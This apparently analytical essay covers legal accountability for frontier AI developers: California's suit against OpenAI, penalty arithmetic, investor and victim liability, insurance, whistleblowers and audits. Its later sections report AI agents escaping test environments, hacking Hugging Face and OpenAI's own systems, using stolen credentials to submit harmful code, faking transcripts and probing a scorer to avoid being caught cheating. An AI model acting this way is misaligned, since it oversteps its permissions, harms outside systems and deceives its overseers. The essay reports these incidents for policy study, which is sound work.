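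Abatement means removing the nuisance. Besides changing its tests, OpenAI might have to find and close any access its agents still have to outside systems, and tell the owners of those systems. Abatement can be expensive, as in the lead paint case, where the court made the companies pay into a fund for inspecting homes and removing hazards.

Restitution returns money or property to the people a company took it from. It fits this case poorly, since Hugging Face did not lose money by buying something from OpenAI under false pretences. Subscribers did pay OpenAI, but it would be hard to show how much of that money they paid because of its statements about testing.

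Disgorgement takes away the profits from the violation, even if no identifiable customer is owed a refund. Since 2024, California's attorney general has been able to seek this remedy in unfair competition cases. The state would still have to connect a profit to the unsafe tests, and a research model for internal use has no sales. The state might argue that careless testing helped OpenAI release other models sooner, but OpenAI could dispute any estimate of what that was worth.

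The case could also bring more disclosure. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see most of it if the parties settle before trial.

### From $400,000 to billions

Bonta is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

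penalty = $2,500 × violations × defendants

If each of 80 losses of control counts once against both defendants, the maximum is $2,500 × 80 × 2, or $400,000.

The total could be far higher if the court counts a misleading statement once for each person who received it. A California trial judge did something like this in a case over pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson and imposing a penalty of $1,250 for each under the Unfair Competition Law and a separate law on false advertising. In 2022 an appeal court removed some communications from the count but left a penalty of $302 million.

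The table shows the maximum for two defendants. The numbers of people are examples, because nobody has established how many Californians saw OpenAI's statements.

| What counts as one violation | Violations per defendant | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished loss of control (80 minus 27) | 53 | $265,000 |
| Any loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| A misleading statement reaching one of 100,000 people | 100,000 | $500 million |
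| A misleading statement reaching one of a million people | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

These figures are maximums. A judge can set a smaller penalty based on how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the constitutional limits on excessive fines also apply. But even a tenth of the last figure would be larger than any plausible total under SB 53, so OpenAI could face a much bigger penalty for one widely read sentence about its tests than for 80 escapes.

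### Other attempts to stop development

After the attack, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it immediately stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely. They also told it to preserve its records and protect staff who report misconduct (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI could lawfully ignore the demand to stop testing, because only a court could turn it into an order, but destroying records after such a warning would be much riskier.

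Florida has asked a court for something close to a licensing system. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and a request for up to $10,000 per violation. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and a third party's approval, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. The injunction would go further than SB 1047, under which developers would have assessed their own models.

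Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes his claim that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction. His claim overstates what they said. Altman had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI wanted rules for every developer. Neither position is the same as agreeing that a Florida judge should restrain one company while its competitors continue.

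The order might also have little effect outside Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that injunctions under the Florida statute are "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge could more easily keep a new model from users in Florida than stop engineers in California from training it.

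In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Courts normally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. A ban on self-improving models would go far beyond a chatbot's advice on self-harm, and a judge would have no accepted test for whether OpenAI had met the condition.

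The four nonprofits are asking for the broadest order, one that would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. Unlike an attorney general, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so they may meet this requirement, but persuading one judge to impose such a limit on an industry will be much harder.

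### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices across the industry. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has opened an industry-wide investigation. Myrow presents the investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

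The FTC's work on privacy shows how published promises can become binding without a licensing system. No general federal law required websites to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but many did, and the agency began to pursue companies that broke their own policies. In 2012 Facebook settled such a case and accepted an order on how it handled users' data. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated that order.

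A developer accused of deception for the first time would usually face much less than that. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its ability to recover consumers' money in court. Its stronger threat is an order that may last 20 years, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation. Such an order could restrain a developer in the long run, but it would do little about a model due for release next month.

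### Courts and the speed of development

Bonta sued 18 weeks after the attack ended, which is fast for a case this complicated. A trial and an appeal could take years, and by then OpenAI may have replaced every model and test environment described in the complaint. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers his weekly newsletter of 22 November and mentions no ruling or other progress.

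Florida's case shows how long even the preliminary steps can take. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). More than six weeks after Uthmeier asked for an urgent order, his motion was still pending. Three days before he filed it, OpenAI had announced that it had voluntarily paused training of its most capable models. The pause makes an urgent order look less necessary, even though the company can end the pause when it chooses.

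Instead of waiting for a trial, Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. When the government sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California's courts presume that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. That would be much harder to show for a narrow order to keep dangerous tests offline than for a ban on training new models.

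## How do disclosures create or limit liability to investors and victims?

Investors and injured people can sue a developer whether or not the attorney general acts, and the developer's safety documents may help either side. A truthful warning tends to protect the developer from investors, who have a weak claim over a danger they knew of when they bought its shares. But the same warning helps victims prove that the developer knew its model was dangerous.

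Suppose a publicly traded developer finds that 30% of novices using its new model can write a workable plan for making a toxic gas, compared with 10% of those using only a search engine. Its staff recommend a strict filter that would cost $5 million. The managers choose a cheaper one, publish the test result in the transparency report and release the model. Months later, a man gets past the filter and kills 12 people with the model's help. The developer's share price falls 5%.

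### What investors have to prove

American investors usually sue over misleading statements under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They have to prove that:

- the company misstated an important fact or told a half-truth about it;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly;
- the statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of its securities;
- they relied on the statement;
- they lost money;
- the deception caused the loss.

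The shareholders in the example would probably lose, because the company had told them what the model could do. They would have a better case if the company had also written that its filter blocked every dangerous request in testing, when two testers had got past it. The test records would show that the company knew this was false, and the share price fell when everyone else found out.

A developer that says nothing about a risk is safer from investor suits than one that says something misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a fuel oil storage company for not warning them about an international rule likely to reduce demand for the oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on misleading statements, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave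 the example of a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas telling them nothing would be a pure omission.

A developer that ignores SB 53 and publishes no transparency report does not face a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) for its silence alone. If it publishes a report on nine reassuring tests and leaves out a tenth that went badly, its shareholders may have a claim. A disclosure law is useful to investors partly because it gets companies to make statements, and investors may be able to sue if those statements turn out to be half-truths.

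A company can also mislead investors by presenting a past event as a possibility. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose this and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the investors' lawsuit proceed, because a warning that something could happen may mislead readers if it has already happened. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle for $350 million.

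The same reasoning could apply to SB 53's confidential incident reports. Suppose a listed developer tells California in March that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt, then tells investors in April that it "could" lose control of a model. The March report would prove what the developer knew and when. But investors might struggle to obtain it, because federal law normally pauses discovery in these cases until a judge decides the claim can proceed.

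### Anthropic's share offering

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the company's registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a financial reason to question the company's safety claims before the offering.

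Anthropic took on this liability in November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If its shares fell 20% below the offering price because of an incident it should have disclosed, the original buyers could claim up to about $16 billion, assuming they still held all the shares. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for concealing an incident from the state is $1 million.

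That liability gives Anthropic good reason to warn investors about almost everything. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. The filing also describes things that have already gone wrong, as *Alphabet* would require. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that Anthropic disclosed seeing models get around network restrictions and give themselves permissions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025.

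But a company can easily list many warnings, and investors may not be able to tell which risks it takes seriously. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger of AI quite a lot. Investors could not easily sue over its tone, however, because courts look for particular facts that a company misstated or left out.

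OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its private investors can already sue under Rule 10b-5, but they generally must prove they personally relied on a false statement. Once a company's shares trade on a large public market, courts let investors presume that its public statements affected the price they paid, which makes it much easier for thousands of them to sue together.

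A stock market listing would therefore increase OpenAI's liability for incidents it has not published. If Bonta is right that the company did not publish most of its loss-of-control incidents, a prospectus that described such incidents only as a future possibility would repeat Alphabet's mistake.

Investor lawsuits don't compensate people injured by a model. They may leave less money for those victims, since a company usually pays shareholders' settlements from the same funds or insurance that would cover victims' claims.

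### How victims can use a risk assessment

Injured people usually have to sue under state law. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury. Courts generally let them use the company's own statements against it. In the example, the transparency report shows that the managers knew what the model could do. The staff's recommendation, which the victims could obtain through discovery, shows that a better precaution was available.

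A well-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the strict filter would have reduced the chance of an attack by two percentage points, and the attack did $400 million of harm. The filter would have prevented an expected loss of $8 million (0.02 × $400 million) and cost $5 million, so by this test the managers were careless. Jurors don't have to do this calculation, but the victims' lawyers can use the numbers in a detailed risk assessment to argue their case. If the assessment is vague, they have to rely on experts.

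SB 53 lets only whistleblowers sue privately, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a victim may still be able to use a violation of the act in an ordinary negligence case. California law presumes that a defendant was careless if its violation of a statute caused the injury and the legislature wrote the statute to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted reasonably.

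Victims could rarely meet this test by pointing to a missing document, because they would have to show that publishing it would have prevented the attack. They would have a better chance with a missing safeguard. If the developer's framework had promised the strict filter, SB 53 would have required the company to use it, and the victims could argue that its absence let the attacker through. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and does not set a standard of care for the public. Courts have not yet settled this question.

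A developer that complies with SB 53 can still be negligent, because obeying every relevant statute is not a complete defence. If it follows a lax framework, it could lose a negligence suit brought by a victim even though the attorney general has no case under the act.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada show how much a company's internal warnings can matter. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They say the company's leaders rejected a safety team's recommendation to tell the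 police and closed the account, and that she then opened another.

OpenAI has admitted banning the account, and Altman has apologised for not reporting it to the police. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the people who make such decisions fail to prioritise safety. He also denied the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, an executive, was involved in the decision.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their relatives began suing OpenAI in April, alleging negligence, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims after a second group joined. British Columbia has also sued, alleging negligence and unsafe product design. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that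 the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school.

The plaintiffs may struggle to establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. California law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. It is an open question whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with a user. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Jay Edelson, also says that ChatGPT was helping to plan murders, an argument that doesn't depend on such a relationship.

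OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It says the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Where the cases are heard could greatly affect the compensation, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

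SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report this user, because its list of reportable incidents does not cover someone who appears to be planning a shooting. The plaintiffs rely instead on records that OpenAI created by monitoring its users. That could make monitoring look legally risky, since a company that doesn't monitor has no record of ignoring a warning. But a jury could also find a company careless for failing to look for an obvious danger.

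### Did the model cause the harm?

Victims must also show that the attack would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. A developer can reply that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, with a search engine or a rival's model. Published tests can help show how likely that is. In the example, 30% of novices succeeded with the model and 10% without it, so the model accounts for 20 of every 30 successes, or 67%.

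| Novices who succeed without the model | Novices who succeed with it | Share of successes due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 67% |
| 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |

A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so by this measure the victims would succeed only in the first row. Some courts have used similar arithmetic in toxic chemical cases. Chat logs showing exactly what the attacker learned from the model could be better evidence than an average.

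This arithmetic also shows why the baseline in a safety test matters. A developer will find a smaller effect if it compares its model with the best one already on sale than if it compares it with a search engine. If every company uses the best model on sale as its baseline, each new model may appear to add little danger, even though together they have made an attack much easier.

### Why insurers exclude AI instead of grading developers

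So far, many insurers have moved towards excluding AI altogether instead of charging careful developers less. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard clauses, available since January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which normally cover injury and property damage. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, although few had yet reached customers' policies.

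These clauses exclude a technology regardless of how safe the developer is. A company with a demanding safety framework and a company with an empty one may both lose cover, in which case neither can lower its premiums by being careful.

Specialist policies give insurers more reason to examine a developer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base these policies on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. Little public evidence suggests that insurers use safety frameworks to set premiums. They seem to prefer their own tests, which is understandable because developers choose what their frameworks contain.

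Some of these policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Policies with that exclusion may be of little use to a frontier developer. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic concedes developers cannot fully control any given output.

A developer must also be candid with its insurer. Under California law, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the customer concealed an important fact, even unintentionally. If the company in the example had hidden the two testers' success from its insurer, it could lose its cover as well as face claims from its shareholders.

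Full disclosure to the insurer would still leave most of the loss uninsured. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Even if that policy covered the gas attack, it would pay at most an eighth of the victims' $400 million. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover the rest (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*).

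Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

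*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market that would speed up adoption rather than slow it. Slowing adoption may be useful when the risk is catastrophic. An insurer that refuses to cover a release until the developer fixes its filter puts more pressure on the developer's managers than a public report does, but only if they would not release the model uninsured.

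### Punitive damages for harm nobody could pay for

Even the richest developers could not pay for the worst disasters. thezvi notes that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and suppliers and lenders would also have claims on the money.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way to make developers guard against the rest of the loss in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, he argues, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked. The developer then pays, in advance, for a disaster that would bankrupt it. A simple version of the calculation is:

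punitive damages = *q* × (*H* − *A*) / *r*

Suppose the chance of the catastrophe, *q*, is one in 10,000, the harm it would do, *H*, is $1 trillion, the most the developer could pay, *A*, is $130 billion, and the chance of the smaller accident, *r*, is 1%. The catastrophe would leave $870 billion of harm uncompensated, which has an expected cost of $87 million. Dividing that by 1% gives punitive damages of $8.7 billion for the smaller accident, so the developer's expected punitive damages equal the expected uncompensated harm.

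American courts would find this hard to adopt without a change in the law. In negligence-type cases, California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, all of which go well beyond ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $400 million of harm, an $8.7 billion award would be about 22 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case.

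The proposal also works only if smaller accidents happen first. If a dangerous model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, a court would have no earlier case in which to impose the damages. And a court would have to estimate *q*, probably from the developer's own risk assessments. If a company had recorded a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, a court could use that figure to award $8.7 billion against it.

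### Does liability make companies less candid?

Research on company finances gives some support to the claim that lawsuits discourage disclosure. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies sued over their disclosures gave investors less information afterwards. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies from some liability for forecasts that include proper warnings. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the change.

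But liability can also encourage candour. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argued that managers announce bad results early partly to reduce the cost of lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's health system began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010). The programme may not explain the whole decline, since claims were apparently falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but admitting errors did not cause the surge in lawsuits that many doctors would have feared.

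How disclosure affects a company's liability seems to depend on who might sue. Early disclosure mostly helps the company against investors, because they sue over what it hid. But a frank risk assessment, even an unpublished one, can hurt the company when victims sue over what it knew and failed to act on. Lawyers worried about victims' lawsuits might advise staff to test less or write less down, and SB 53 would do little to stop them.

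OpenAI published its misalignment policy and six more cases in September 2026, while dozens of Tumbler Ridge claims were pending, so the threat of liability had not stopped all disclosure. If Bonta is right, however, OpenAI also withheld many other incidents.

### What a safe harbour should protect

Aviation offers a good model for a narrow safe harbour. An American pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use its investigators' factual findings. These protections make it less risky for people to explain what went wrong, while airlines remain liable for crashes.

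Courts generally don't allow a victim to prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements made after an accident, since companies might otherwise delay them. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases therefore probably can't use OpenAI's later improvements to its threat reporting as proof that its earlier reporting was negligent.

A much broader safe harbour would protect developers from liability for the harm itself in return for disclosure. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed giving AI developers immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they published technical details of their models. If similar immunity covered catastrophic harm, investors and insurers would have much less reason to read the disclosures. It would also protect developers who disclosed a danger but did nothing about it.

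A narrow safe harbour is easiest to justify for prompt reports of near misses, because the reports can help other developers avoid an accident and near misses are otherwise easy to hide. The safe harbour should not protect false statements, late reports or the underlying evidence. In the gas example, it might stop the victims' lawyers from presenting the company's report of the testers' success to a jury as an admission of fault. The lawyers could still obtain the test logs and the staff's recommendation, and ask the managers why they had rejected a $5 million filter.

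## Who finds out whether a disclosure is true and complete?

For now, mostly the developer's own staff and the outsiders it chooses to let in find out whether a disclosure is true and complete. Watchdog groups can spot a gap in a published report, but someone has to compare the report with test logs, alerts and internal messages to tell whether it is false. Before 2028, no American state will require a frontier developer to open those records to an independent auditor.

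An incomplete disclosure is harder to catch than a false one. If a company claims that staff watched every agent, an investigator can check the monitoring logs. But if a company publishes 27 incidents and omits others, the investigator has no specific claim to check and has to search for the missing ones. In OpenAI's case, the alleged total of 80 incidents emerged only after the attorney general served a subpoena.

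Outsiders can't be sure which companies the law covers, because SB 53 applies above a threshold of training computation and developers don't have to publish how much they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only one publicly known large frontier developer, OpenAI, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the act.

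### Employees

California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct to the government, and SB 53 made more conduct illegal. Any employee of a large developer can now report a misleading safety statement, a concealed incident, a missing transparency report or a failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, so the law protects them even if they turn out to be wrong.

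The act gives narrower protection to people who report company conduct they think is dangerous but legal. For these reports, it protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear how broadly courts will read "covered". The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk.

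Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn the state in late May, when agents first reached the internet. SB 53 would have protected her, whatever her job, if she reasonably believed that the company had broken its own framework. If she merely found the agents' behaviour alarming, the law would have protected her only if she was a covered employee with reason to fear a disaster on the statute's scale. A cautious lawyer might well have advised her not to report.

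She could also have used the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the summary does not go to any officer or director whom the report implicates. The quarterly summary may be the most useful part, because directors who were warned in writing can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

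But a company may easily work out who wrote an anonymous report if only a dozen people could have known about the test it describes, and the act doesn't expressly stop the company from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies and punishes her, she has a claim under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause for what she wrote.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and an injunction. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have treated her the same way if she hadn't made the report. This private claim is a stronger deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at no more than $10,000. The fine for hiding a bad test result could be a hundred times larger than the fine for sacking the employee who reported it.

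SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. Many employees are evidently willing to speak in public, since Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 from leading AI companies signed a letter calling for development to slow down. But signing a letter about the industry is much safer than giving a reporter the logs of a particular test.

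Contractors, who often do the testing, have even less protection. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights but finds the protections inadequate. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois largely follows California and also lets covered employees call the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace complaints.

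Whistleblowers are the only check that can work without the company's cooperation and before an incident becomes public. But a regulator can't count on one coming forward, and an employee can report only what she happens to see.

### Auditors

An auditor checks disclosures even if no one has complained. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits. New York and California dropped the requirement from their bills, the RAISE Act and SB 53, and only Illinois enacted it.

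The Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes each deviation and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state. A developer that does not get the audit done faces civil penalties under the act.

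Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor may read the unredacted versions of published documents and anything else reasonably necessary. The bill as the Illinois Senate passed it also let a developer protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises and restricting them from taking notes or copying documents. The Illinois General Assembly's text gave officials access only to a redacted report, so the auditor, whom the developer pays, would see more than the attorney general, who enforces the law.

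That version also limited the audit to one section of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents was in the next section, so an auditor would have to check whether the developer had a process for identifying incidents, but perhaps not whether it had failed to report one. Lawyers differ on what the audit covers under the enacted law. Wilson Sonsini says that it covers the framework requirements, while Levi and colleagues say that it covers the act's obligations generally. Illinois should settle the point before 2028, because unreported incidents are the hardest for outsiders to find.

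Audits are more likely to catch repeated breaches than a single one. If a developer makes 100 specific promises a year and breaks five, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one breach. If the developer breaks only one, the chance falls to 20%, even if it was the promise to test for bioweapons risk. A sensible auditor would therefore check every promise about the worst risks and sample the rest.

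Even a thorough auditor can't make a vague framework strict, or review the results of a test that the developer chose not to run.

#### Who pays the auditor

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Senate's version banned the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and stopped the developer from making payment depend on the result. Those rules are worthwhile, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

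The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The factories already had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less.

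Illinois adopted none of those three changes, at least in the Senate's text. It could add the first two fairly cheaply, because its agency can already charge developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because rerunning a frontier model's safety tests takes scarce experts and access to the model, while a second inspector can check a chimney by putting in another probe.

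As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let the public report their misconduct. The state's SB 813, in its original form, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. Neither version required frontier developers to let an auditor in. SB 813's defence would also have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, a problem the Gujarat experiment fixed by no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

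### The METR and Redwood investigation

The most detailed outside check so far happened because OpenAI agreed to it. After the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their account was 91 pages long and that OpenAI's report, published the same day, was 37.

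The outside investigators changed the public's understanding of the attack. According to the first accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal a test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The investigators also found that agents had faked parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious trials.

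OpenAI set the limits. The investigators could examine activity from 26 June to 13 July, a period of 18 days, and answer seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, listed what the agreement left out in a post under the same title:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had got into the company's and other organisations' systems;
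- whether OpenAI investigated the attack properly;
- whether its planned fixes were any good.

The period also excluded the agents' first escapes, in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators had agreed not to ask what managers knew in May or why testing resumed, which are the questions a prosecutor would most want answered. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that their report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI’s organizational failures".

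Even within those limits the work was difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they relied on AI agents to read them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when that agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident of catching it if it had. The investigators also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

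OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators handled this well by stating on the first page that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Under SB 53, a developer describes its own redactions. Readers learn more when someone other than the developer has seen the missing text and tells them whether it matters.

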